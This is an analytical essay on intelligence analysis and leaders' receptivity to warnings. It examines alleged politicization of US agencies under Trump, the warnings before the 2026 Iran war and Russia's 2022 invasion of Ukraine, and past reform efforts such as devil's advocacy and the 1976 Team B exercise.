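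The CIA has not published the results, and Harris could not establish how many of the thousands of eligible employees had responded to the voluntary survey. Without that figure, a rise in the number of employees worried about political influence is hard to interpret. If the number of respondents rose from 300 to 600 and the number who were worried rose from 60 to 120, the share would still be 20 percent. Worried employees might be especially keen to respond, or too afraid to, and some of the most worried may already have left. Their worry also doesn't show that anyone changed a report.

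Other evidence is more direct but equally hard to check. Two former officials and one current official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*. They did not say which subjects the analysts avoided. Himes said there was "absolutely evidence" of such hesitation, citing a legally required survey of the whole intelligence workforce in which employees reported political pressure in 2025. He becomes chairman of the House intelligence committee in January 2027 and plans to investigate, The Jerusalem Post reports in *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. He has seen evidence that the public has not, but he also has a political interest in the matter as a leading opponent of the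 administration.

A fall in the number of reports would not prove that analysts were censoring themselves out of fear, because staff cuts and a dispute between agencies could also reduce output. Gabbard cut her office's staff by about 40 percent, and Ratcliffe promised to cut more than 1,000 CIA positions over several years. A feud between the two agencies also disrupted joint work, although a US intelligence official told Banco and Landay that the CIA had recently begun to co-author some of the council's assessments again.

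Better evidence would come from comparing drafts with final texts, or subjects on which the president had taken a public position with those on which he had not. If analysts were censoring themselves, unwelcome findings should have become rarer mainly on subjects where he had taken a position. Nobody outside the agencies has the documents to make that comparison.

### Warnings before the war with Iran

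The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and an Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within days Iran had halted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the regime was still in control six months later. Curlee writes that the White House seemed "blindsided" by both the halt in shipping and the regime's survival because it had shut out, punished or ignored analysis. Punishing analysts and ignoring them are different failures, because if fear had silenced the analysts, the White House would have had no warning to ignore.

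The evidence strongly suggests that analysts warned that the regime would probably survive. In a report completed about a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council judged that even a large-scale assault was unlikely to oust Iran's military and clerical establishment, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune (2026), reported that the council expected the same outcome even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders.

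Gabbard took similar warnings to the Oval Office days before the attack. She told Trump that killing Khamenei would probably bring to power a more radical government determined to get nuclear weapons, and that Iran would quickly close the strait and strike American troops and partners in the region, according to Israel Hayom's *Trump received a warning on Iran fallout* (2026), which summarizes The Wall Street Journal. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned in several briefings that Iran would close the strait with drones, missiles and mines, according to Newser's *Top General Warned of Strait Closure Before War* (2026).

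The danger to the strait had also been known for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026) reports that participants in years of government war games said Iran closed the strait every time. John Bolton, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said it was "impossible to believe" that the closure had surprised the president.

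Most of these accounts rest on anonymous officials, who have an interest in appearing to have been right. But the first reports about the council's assessment appeared on March 7 and 9, when nobody yet knew whether the regime would survive. Gabbard and Ratcliffe also spoke on the record. Gabbard told senators that the agencies had long expected Iran to use the strait as leverage, and Ratcliffe said the White House had received analysis of it (Washington Times, 2026). The White House says that Trump knew Iran would try to stop shipping and that his administration had prepared for it.

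Pentagon and National Security Council planners significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, according to CNN's *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz*. In June 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called closure "economic suicide" for Iran. Planners had also expected Iran to rely on mines, which would have blocked its own tankers. Iran instead used mainly missiles and drones, and its own oil kept moving for weeks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American planning had always included a closure, but one somewhat different from what happened.

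Trump had some reason to doubt the warnings, since Iran had left the strait open after the June 2025 strikes. But those strikes targeted nuclear sites, while the 2026 attack targeted the regime, and Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, thinks this difference is why Iran closed the strait. According to Newser, Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably capitulate. The council had not expected the regime to fall, but that did not rule out capitulation.

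Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* cites Betts and calls this "permission capture", in which good intelligence loses influence because a president prefers advisers who make action sound easier. Prime Minister Netanyahu had told Trump that the regime could collapse, a scenario Ratcliffe reportedly called "farcical". Just Security rejects the view that Trump simply made a defensible choice between conflicting assessments, because his own senior officials had dismissed regime change so bluntly.

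That reply is more convincing for regime change than for the strait. Israel Hayom reports that Hegseth and Caine presented "decisive" military options and repeatedly promised to manage any difficulties. Trump therefore heard about the risks and received reassurance from some of the same people, much as Johnson received conflicting advice about bombing North Vietnam.

On the public evidence, Trump received warnings about both the strait and the regime and set them aside. This fits Betts's argument and counts against the idea that punishment had silenced the agencies. The council produced an unwelcome report nine months after Gabbard removed its leaders, and Gabbard also delivered unwelcome news. In May 2026 the CIA told policymakers that Iran could withstand an American naval blockade for at least three to four months, according to another Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer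 (2026). Curlee wrote in July of crises that "no one was willing to forecast", but the Iran warnings better fit what she told Reuters in November, that "analysts still do the work" and that the White House had made them irrelevant.

Partial self-censorship could still have occurred. In the invented example, half of the unwelcome reports reach the president. Trump also called Gabbard in to ask about Iran, which made it hard for her to say nothing. Analysts can more easily avoid a subject that no one has asked about, and if they never write a warning, there is no document to leak.

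### The case that the administration was correcting bias

Trump describes his overhaul of the agencies as a fight against a "deep state", as Myre (2026) recounts in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*. His officials argue that analysts had politicized intelligence long before 2025 and that the administration is restoring objectivity. If they are right about the bias, some removals could make later reports more informative.

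Their main example is the January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Gabbard's ODNI said in *Russia Hoax Whistleblower Threatened, Multiple Attempts to Report Wrongdoing Were Ignored* (2025) that a senior intelligence official had spent six years trying to expose "manipulated intelligence". Ratcliffe had the CIA review how the agencies had produced the assessment. Curlee, otherwise very critical of him, accepts that the review identified real problems. The drafters had worked to a compressed schedule and had restricted access to the evidence too tightly. The agencies had also included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia, over the objections of senior analysts.

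These faults in how the agencies worked don't show that the conclusion was wrong. Curlee replies that the Senate Intelligence Committee had examined the assessment and endorsed it with bipartisan support, including from Rubio, then a senator. She adds that a legitimate review did not require a criminal investigation of Brennan or the loss of officers' clearances. The committee's support is good evidence for the assessment's main conclusion, but it doesn't excuse the use of the dossier.

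An administration correcting bias would hold welcome and unwelcome reports to the same standard, but Curlee describes a case in which this one apparently did not. In July 2026 Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House declassified documents to support him. They included a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat him. The agencies' coordinated judgment had been that China did not intend to affect the election. The note lacked a date, an authoring office and a description of its sources, all of which the agencies' own standards require. The CIA had withdrawn 19 other reports, citing those same standards.

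## Why the same warning persuades some governments and not others

Four years before the Trump administration set aside warnings about Iran, the Biden administration believed its agencies' warning that Russia would invade Ukraine and spent almost four months trying to convince other governments. Britain and the Baltic states agreed, but France, Germany and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, doubted that Russia would attack. Few cases show how so many governments responded to much the same warning.

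### What receptivity means

Receptivity is a leader's readiness to take an assessment seriously and let it affect a decision. It depends on how much a report changes the leader's estimate of the danger, and on how high that estimate must be before the leader acts. When leaders already expect an attack, their agreement with a warning is little evidence of receptivity. Their response to a surprising or unwelcome report is a better test, because receptive leaders will change their minds about as much as the evidence justifies.

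The concept of receptivity can lead to circular reasoning. If historians call leaders receptive because they acted on a warning, then the claim that receptive leaders act on warnings is true by definition. Historians need separate evidence of receptivity, such as how a leader treated earlier reports.

Studying only failures cannot show what would have worked. Suppose governments received vague warnings before 18 of 20 successful surprise attacks, and equally vague warnings before 18 of 20 attacks that they thwarted. Vagueness would not explain why some attacks succeeded, but someone who studied only the successful attacks could conclude that it did.

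### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He concludes that preventing an attack requires both precise, tactical-level intelligence and decision-makers who are willing to listen and act. He thinks better analysis and more imagination matter less. A tactical warning identifies roughly who will attack, where and when, whereas a strategic warning might be only that war with Japan is likely.

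Most of the warnings before Pearl Harbor were strategic, although a few tactical ones concerned Hawaii, according to an essay in E-International Relations that draws on Dahl's book. It was also unclear who should respond. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), officials in Washington and Hawaii received reports, but everyone seemed to think someone else had the full picture.

Six months later, American codebreakers in Hawaii, led by Joseph Rochefort, suspected that the letters "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway. The base there sent an uncoded report that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. This was strong evidence, since the Japanese would hardly have sent that message if AF were anywhere else.

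Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, still had to choose between Rochefort's team and a rival group of naval intelligence officers. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) records an argument for preparing. If the fleet prepared for an attack on June 3 and none came, the navy might "look silly", but the ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the fleet was unprepared and the Japanese struck, the navy would suffer another Pearl Harbor. Because a false alarm would do little harm, Nimitz did not need to be certain. He sided with Rochefort, recalled a task force from the South Pacific and had it at sea by May 28.

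Dahl's two conditions fit both battles, but so do other explanations. One Air University reviewer reads Dahl as saying that analysts presented the available information in both cases and that the main difference was the commanders. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) instead emphasizes how one man convinced Nimitz to trust his analysis. Betts's objection to Levite, that the United States was already at war by June 1942, also applies to Dahl's comparison.

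Cases that met only one condition are more informative. The unheeded warning about Kuwait in 1990 shows that precision is not enough. In Israel in October 1973, Golda Meir acted quickly once she had a specific warning, which suggests that the two conditions are connected. If precision makes leaders receptive, some of what looks like unwillingness to listen is the result of imprecise intelligence. Dahl could have explored this further, but a reviewer in Air University's *Strategic Studies Quarterly* points out that his treatment of 1973 covers only why the Americans failed to foresee the attack, not how receptive Israel's leaders were.

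### Warning as persuasion

Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) give more weight to the person who delivers the warning. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, a chapter of their book *Warning about War*, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. According to Faculti's summary of the book, also titled *Warning about War*, they challenge accounts that mainly blame leaders for being unreceptive or lacking political will.

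On one account, a leader has to notice a warning, accept it, give it priority over other business and feel moved to act, and the warning can fail at any of these stages. Whether it succeeds depends on the source's credibility and relationship with the recipient, the content and timing of the message, and the recipient's political situation and agenda. For example, a leader may believe a stranger's warning about a distant war and still do nothing, because an election is a month away and the warning suggests no useful response.

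American doctrine has adopted a similar idea. Proctor (2024), writing for the National Intelligence University, defines "explicit warning" as purposeful and persuasive communication to decision-makers with the authority and responsibility to act. By this definition, the FBI's Phoenix memo before the September 11 attacks never became an explicit warning.

Judging warnings by their persuasiveness can be unfair to those who produce them. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024) requires a convincing warning to judge probability and harm clearly and also to show that it can persuade policymakers. Even the clearest warning will fail that test if a leader refuses to listen to anyone. It would be fairer to ask whether a reasonable reader would have found the warning convincing, although historians may disagree about the answer.

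### What Washington and London shared

American agencies noticed a Russian buildup near Ukraine in April 2021, but their alarm faded when the Kremlin said it would withdraw the troops. They knew much more by mid-October, when advisers briefed Biden. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, recounts that the briefing drew on intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images. The advisers expected Russia to attack on several fronts during the winter and take Kyiv within days.

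At the G20 summit in Rome on October 30 and 31, Biden shared some details with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, privately briefed Zelensky on November 2. In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors accepted her evidence. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had in place.

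Washington then began publishing some of its intelligence. On December 3 The Washington Post reported, citing a declassified document, that Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. On February 3 American officials revealed a Russian plan to justify an invasion with a fake video of Ukrainian atrocities. Britain did its own analysis and publicly agreed.

Some of the most specific intelligence went to Kyiv. On January 12 William Burns, the CIA director, told Zelensky that Russia intended to seize the airport at Hostomel, northwest of the capital, and use it to fly in troops.

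The agencies were less successful at predicting the date. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that American officials thought an invasion on January 20 was likely, and that Biden told allies it could come on February 16. Russia attacked on February 24. Jones notes that officials eventually stopped giving dates amid concern that they were "crying wolf".

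### Paris, Berlin and Kyiv

French leaders who doubted the Americans were following their own experts. France's military intelligence service followed the buildup closely but disagreed with the Americans about what it meant. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his services thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack. The service changed its mind only on the evening before the invasion, when it received intelligence from NATO allies, Gustafson and colleagues report. The government soon removed the service's director, General Éric Vidaud, whose agency had judged a large invasion unlikely, according to The Washington Times (2022).

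In Germany both the intelligence and the policymakers' response seem to have been weak. Bruno Kahl, the head of the foreign intelligence service (BND), said afterwards that his agency had been confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks before it happened. On February 16 the BND told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but nobody had yet given the order. Michaels concludes that the BND warned later than other Western services and seemed less sure of Vladimir Putin's intentions.

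The February 16 judgment was close to Washington's, since Biden said only about two days later that he was convinced an attack was coming. But Gustafson and colleagues cite a report that Kahl told Burns shortly before the invasion that it would not happen. Kahl was in Kyiv when it began and had to leave by car. He says he knew the dangers and had gone at the Ukrainian government's request.

German officials also showed little interest in the possibility of a large war. Outside experts they consulted told Michaels that few in government wanted to discuss it. She examined what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published between November 1, 2021 and February 23, 2022, and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. Officials could therefore have taken the danger seriously without seeing any American intelligence. But other analysts thought a full invasion unlikely,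 so officials would also have had to know which experts to believe.

Ukraine's military intelligence service agreed with the Americans more than President Zelensky did. On November 20, 2021, its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said Russia would attack in January or February and that his agency's view of the timing nearly matched Washington's. Zelensky and his inner circle thought Putin was bluffing. Valery Zaluzhny, the commander in chief, wanted to mobilize faster but met what he called "political barriers".

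Ukrainian intelligence producers were also partly wrong. The military expected the main attack in the Donbas, in the east, and thought the forces north of Kyiv were a diversion. Gustafson and colleagues estimate that, as a result, Russia outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1 at the start.

| Country | Its own agencies | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Expected an invasion | Believed the warning and shared it |
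| France | Saw the buildup but thought an invasion unlikely | Doubted the warning, as their agency did |
| Germany | Warned late and with less confidence | Showed little interest in the possibility |
| Ukraine | Military intelligence expected an attack, but the army misjudged its direction | Thought Putin was bluffing and delayed mobilization |

### Four explanations for the disbelief

Governments can respond differently to the same warning without any of them reasoning badly. The table below gives an invented example, in which two governments start with different estimates of the chance of an invasion. A government that sees the sources gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 8. A government that sees only a summary gives it a ratio of 3, because it cannot rule out a mistake.

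| Chance of invasion before the warning | After seeing the sources | After seeing only a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 30 percent | 14 percent |
| 30 percent | 77 percent | 56 percent |

Every government updated correctly, yet their final estimates range from 14 to 77 percent. Differences in prior beliefs and access to evidence could therefore account for much of the disagreement in 2021, and bias need only explain the rest.

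The mistaken American estimate on Iraq in 2002 had damaged the credibility of US intelligence, and allies questioned its reliability at the November 2021 briefings. They had some reason to discount the warning. But Britain had made the same mistake about Iraq and still believed the warning about Ukraine, and Canada sided with Washington at NATO although it had refused to join the Iraq war. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, so they had probably seen more of the evidence than other allies. The Biden administration also had less reason to exaggerate than the Bush administration had in 2002, because it was trying to prevent a war rather than win support for one.

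**Disbelief that an invasion would be rational** could explain the doubts of all three governments. Many experts argued in early 2022 that Russia's force was too small to take Kyiv or Kharkiv without massive losses, according to The Moscow Times (2024). The experts were largely right about the military problem, and the French were right about the toll. By August 2023, American officials put Russian casualties at about 300,000.

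Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the French mistakenly inferred Putin's decision from their own estimate of how badly a war would hurt Russia. His decision depended on what he expected, and American agencies had evidence that Russia thought it could take Kyiv in 72 hours. The agencies also overrated the Russian army, which made an invasion look more feasible to them than to the French and may have made their correct forecast easier to believe.

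*Blinded by Bias* (2025), by the Dutch think tank HCSS, adds that after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, France saw Russia as a threat that diplomacy could handle. HCSS interviewed 44 senior officials at NATO and in five governments, and it blames psychological biases as well as gaps in intelligence. The interviews took place after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when officials knew which view had been wrong, and some may have found it easier to admit to a general bias than to a particular error.

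Before the invasion, Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause panic, drive people out of the country and wreck the economy. Estimates put the damage from the invasion scare at more than $15 billion. He also worried that a full mobilization would let Putin accuse Ukraine of provoking a fight. These were serious reasons to stay calm in public, but they applied much less to the French and German governments.

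They do not explain private disbelief. A leader who believed the warning but feared a panic could have reinforced Kyiv quietly. Zelensky later told journalists that he and his advisers had thought the Russian moves were only threats, which suggests that he did doubt the warning. The consequences of believing it may have encouraged his doubt.

American officials withheld many details to protect their sources. When Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed them for specifics in November, they gave him none. One German official told Michaels that Berlin was sceptical of the published American and British assessments because it did not know the sources. French military intelligence changed its mind late, which also suggests that more or better evidence could persuade a doubter.

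Burns told Zelensky about Hostomel in person six weeks before the invasion, yet Russian forces still achieved tactical surprise there. This counts against the idea that a specific warning is enough to persuade a leader. Meir had believed a specific warning in 1973, but it came from her own country's service and gave her only hours to decide. Zelensky's warning came from a foreign government, and the repeated false dates that followed gave him new reasons for doubt.

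These explanations overlap too much for one case to separate them. The Baltic states were outside the Five Eyes and still believed the warning, but they had long feared Russia and had capable intelligence services of their own. Estonia's service published its own judgment that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. On the available evidence, disbelief that Putin would accept the consequences of an invasion seems to explain the most, and the limits on intelligence sharing made that disbelief harder to correct.

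### Planning without agreement

After about a month of briefings, Washington and the doubting allies agreed to start planning for a Russian invasion, though they still disagreed about whether it would happen. In the invented example above, even the most skeptical government ends up estimating a 14 percent chance of invasion. If precautions are worth taking above 10 percent, that government should prepare even though it still thinks an invasion is unlikely.

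The compromise produced results. Jones says the warning gave governments time to prepare sanctions and military aid. Britain and the United States also used it to justify sending weapons before the invasion, according to Gustafson and colleagues. Persuading governments to plan was evidently easier than persuading them to change their forecasts. But the warning did not prevent the war, and prevention is the outcome Dahl's theory is meant to explain. The leaders who believed the warning most firmly had ruled out fighting Russia themselves, and Putin invaded despite their threats of sanctions.

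### Producers and consumers in 2022

Among the governments that doubted the warning, Ukraine's is the strongest case for Betts's argument. Its president delayed mobilization despite a specific warning from Washington and a broadly similar one from his own military intelligence. But the army was wrong about the direction of the attack, so Kyiv would have been exposed even under a more receptive president, unless he had overruled his commanders.

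The French case is evidence against Betts, because the error began with France's intelligence service. French leaders trusted that service over an American summary that gave no sources, which is hardly neglecting intelligence. In Germany, blame is still disputed. Kahl says people dismissed the BND's warnings as fearmongering, while Robert Habeck, then vice chancellor, said the agency had warned late and at first misjudged Moscow's intentions. Settling the matter would require the BND's reports and a record of who read them.

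The American case also shows that leaders who are receptive to intelligence may accept its errors too. Biden had handled relations with Ukraine as vice president, and some of his advisers remembered how Russia had surprised them in Crimea in 2014, so they were already inclined to believe the warning. They also accepted their agencies' judgment that Kyiv would fall within days. Some critics think this mistake delayed arms deliveries that Ukraine could have used. A more skeptical White House might have questioned that forecast, but it might also have dismissed the warning of the invasion.

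## Proposed reforms and the evidence for them

Leaders who listen to an intelligence agency can accept its errors along with its correct warnings, as Biden did in 2022. A useful reform therefore has to do more than make leaders listen. Reformers have tried to expose leaders to disagreement, change how closely analysts work with them, improve leaders' judgment and protect analysts who bring bad news.

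Betts doubted nearly all of these remedies. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he argued that they either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. He also expected reforms to weaken over time.

### Assuming the worst

One remedy for surprise is worst-case analysis, in which analysts work out the most damaging thing an adversary could do and leaders prepare for it. This avoids the need to judge the adversary's intentions, which Israeli analysts misjudged in 1973 and French analysts misjudged in 2022. Betts objected that constant readiness is expensive and can provoke the adversary, and that repeated false alarms make people less alert.

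Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss. In the earlier invented example of a neighbor that may attack, acting only on warnings cost 135 units over 1,000 months and prevented losses of 400. Constant readiness, which means taking the precaution every month, would cost 1,000 units and prevent losses of 500. But if each attack would cost 200 units, constant readiness would save 9,000 units after expenses, compared with 7,865 for acting only on warnings.

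This calculation leaves out provocation and fatigue, so it overstates the case for constant readiness. Worst-case planning still makes sense for small precautions against very large losses, such as keeping a border garrison at full strength over a holiday. It is a poor guide to whether to start a war, because the worst-case assumption about Iraq's weapons in 2002 was also the argument for invading.

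### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed a system of multiple advocacy in 1972. In this system, officials argue for competing views before the president, and a neutral manager, usually the national security adviser, ensures that each view has a capable advocate. George required that there be "no major maldistribution" of power, competence, information or bargaining skill among the advocates.

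Betts replied that a president can rarely equalize such things by design. Doing so would help bad arguments as much as good ones, and a leader without expertise would still have to choose between experts who disagree.

President Johnson heard serious dissent over Vietnam from both directions, so he could regard his own policy as the moderate one. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation in a long memorandum of October 1964. The following April, CIA director John McCone warned that sending more ground troops would fail without much heavier bombing.

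Merging the agencies would spare leaders from choosing between rival assessments, but it would also make a shared mistake easier to miss. According to Dujmovic, Betts told policymakers in his 2007 book that they cannot insist on both multiple opinions and a single coordinated line.

### Devil's advocates

Sometimes nobody in the government holds the view that leaders need to hear. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the consensus, whether or not they believe the argument. The name comes from a Catholic official who prepared the case against candidates for sainthood.

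After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 took US intelligence by surprise, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted to make devil's advocacy routine. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how the plan failed. Colby's staff tried the idea at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then interviewed intelligence managers about making it permanent, which most of them opposed.

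Some managers thought a devil's advocate would take increasingly extreme positions because everyone knew he was playing a part. One asked what a policymaker should do with a contrary view that the agencies did not believe. George Carver, who had negotiated the count of enemy fighters in Saigon in 1967, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought the challenge should be aimed at analysts instead of leaders. He thought an outsider could remind analysts of something they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise, under which a senior officer would play devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on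 it.

Betts shared the managers' worry about artificiality. Leaders can easily dismiss an objection when they know someone has to make it, and they will pay less attention each time. Laboratory experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001 give him some support. People who faced a sincere dissenter produced more original thoughts than people who faced someone playing the role.

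American agencies tried again after September 11, 2001. Within days, the CIA created a Red Cell, a small unit that writes unconventional memos to provoke thought. The 9/11 Commission called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and a 2004 law required the new director of national intelligence to arrange for alternative analysis.

It is hard to tell whether such units help. The Red Cell's accuracy would be a poor measure, because its staff deliberately write about unlikely possibilities. A better measure would be how often analysts or leaders revised an estimate after reading a memorandum, and whether the revision made the estimate more accurate.

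Individual cases are not encouraging. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after the 1973 war, but the country was still surprised in 2023. Before the bin Laden raid, a Red Team gave President Obama a low estimate of the likelihood that bin Laden was in the compound, and Obama complained of confusion, much as managers had feared in 1974. However, a team that prevented a disaster would leave much less evidence.

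### The Team B exercise of 1976

The best-known American attempt at organized disagreement used a rival team whose members believed what they were arguing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, thought the national estimates had been underrating Soviet strategic weapons. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorize a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate already in progress. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and repeated its request in April 1976. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

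The exercise had three B Teams, each with access to the same secret data as the government's analysts, who became known as the A Team. One B Team studied Soviet air defenses and another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it.

Both sides wrote their drafts separately and then met formally three times. The committee found that the technical discussions involved real give-and-take and that those panels contributed constructively. The debate over Soviet objectives went badly. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face well-known and articulate opponents, and neither side conceded much on the broader issues.

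In its December 1976 report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Pipes's panel accused the official estimators of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as one does. American strategists believed that neither side could win a nuclear war, so, the panel argued, the estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough weapons to deter one. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It thought that Soviet leaders might expect to be strong enough within about ten years to pursue their aims much more aggressively.

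The panel also criticized the estimators for looking at each Soviet weapons program in isolation. *From the Archives* (2025), the National Institute for Public Policy's favorable introduction to the report, says that the report also exposed political pressure and rivalry between agencies, and that some of the faults it revealed still affect American assessments.

Details soon leaked, and The New York Times reported on December 26, 1976, that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. The Senate committee called this incorrect. An official letter that accompanied the estimate, held in the CIA's files, also denied that pressure from Team B had shaped its judgments. The letter came from an agency with a reputation to protect, but the committee had studied the documents and interviewed people on both sides.

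### Whether Team B was politicized

The committee accepted that outsiders could legitimately review the estimates. But it found that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, because they represented only one segment of opinion.

Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He had read the board's correspondence and thought its members called earlier estimates deficient because they disagreed with the conclusions. He also pointed out that agencies could already dissent from an estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA did.

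Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a one-sided panel suited the exercise, which was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used strategists who had doubted the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviets led in missiles.

Moynihan's reply justifies appointing such a panel, but it also means that the panel's overall verdict was weak evidence. Suppose analysts chosen for their gloomy views would report a grave threat 95 percent of the time if the threat were grave and 90 percent of the time if it were not. Their verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. Any value in their report would lie in specific facts and arguments that others could check.

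Ford also had a political reason to allow the exercise, because Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the 1976 Republican nomination and attacking détente, Ford's policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Rovner's description of Team B as indirect politicization therefore seems a fair account of how the exercise came about, but the evidence that the exercise changed the official estimate is much weaker. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about the psychology of analysis, said the name "Team A/Team B" made him think of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

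### How accurate Team B was

The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is true.

Wallop had a good case against the earlier estimates. By his account, their drafters first said the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that they would not exceed the American number by much, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. The first two judgments proved wrong, so Team B was right that the estimators had repeatedly underrated the growth of the Soviet missile force.

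Team B's own forecasts did worse. The panel thought the Soviet Union might have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, when Team B was describing a relentless buildup. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested it might have deployed such a system. Analysts reasoned in a similar way about Iraq in 2002, when finding no weapons did little to change their minds.

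The most important question was whether Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack, a danger that became known as the "window of vulnerability". Podvig (2008) uses Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* to argue that the danger was not real. He adds that even a theoretical first-strike ability would probably have brought Moscow no political gain, because the result was so uncertain and the United States could still have retaliated.

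The panel was more accurate about some aspects of Soviet military thinking. As Wallop pointed out, Soviet military writers did treat nuclear war as something to prepare to fight. But the panel too readily inferred what the country could do from what its officers wrote.

Team B was influential despite these errors. By 1978, Moynihan wrote, its view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability". In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, published ten years after the exercise, Pipes argued that it had helped turn American strategists away from the idea that neither side could win a nuclear war. Betts's general objection to these remedies applies here, since the exercise corrected one bias in the estimates by giving leaders an authoritative version of the opposite bias.

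The committee recommended more outside reviews, but by panels with a broad range of views and under closer supervision. Hart accepted that worst-case analysis was useful, but thought a national estimate should give the director's best judgment of what was likely to happen.

### Kent, Gates and the distance between analysts and leaders

Reformers also disagree about how closely analysts should work with the people they advise. Sherman Kent argued for distance in a 1949 book that shaped American practice for decades. Schmitt explains in *Truth to Power?* that Kent saw analysts as social scientists who would approach the truth through systematic research, much as physical scientists do. Kent thought analysts needed to work apart from policymakers, who had preferences and departments to defend. The CIA belongs to no policy department, and its headquarters are in the Virginia suburbs, some way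 from the White House.

In Curlee's summary, Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, warned of the opposite danger, that analysts who do not know what leaders are trying to decide will write papers that nobody reads. The White House seems to have ignored Kent's own board when it rejected the domino theory in 1964, and the Yugoslavia estimate of 1990 had little more effect.

Analysts who keep their distance from policymakers can still be biased. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the Soviets were behind international terrorism. According to Gates, analysts first set out to prove him wrong rather than examine the whole question. They showed that Moscow did not direct all terrorism, but their early drafts left out well-documented indirect support for terrorist groups. Schmitt adds that the CIA's prestige in the Cold War depended partly on correcting the Pentagon's estimates, which gave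 its analysts an institutional reason to disagree.

Kent himself could be slow to accept that events had proved him wrong. His office had judged in September 1962 that the Soviets would not put missiles in Cuba. After the crisis he wrote that the mistake had in a sense been validated, because putting them there turned out to be as unwise as his analysts had thought.

Closeness to policymakers has also led to failures. President Kennedy trusted Allen Dulles about the Bay of Pigs, and some CIA analysts accused Gates of slanting their work when he edited it in the 1980s. Betts, whom Curlee cites, observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization when they simply dislike the other side's conclusions.

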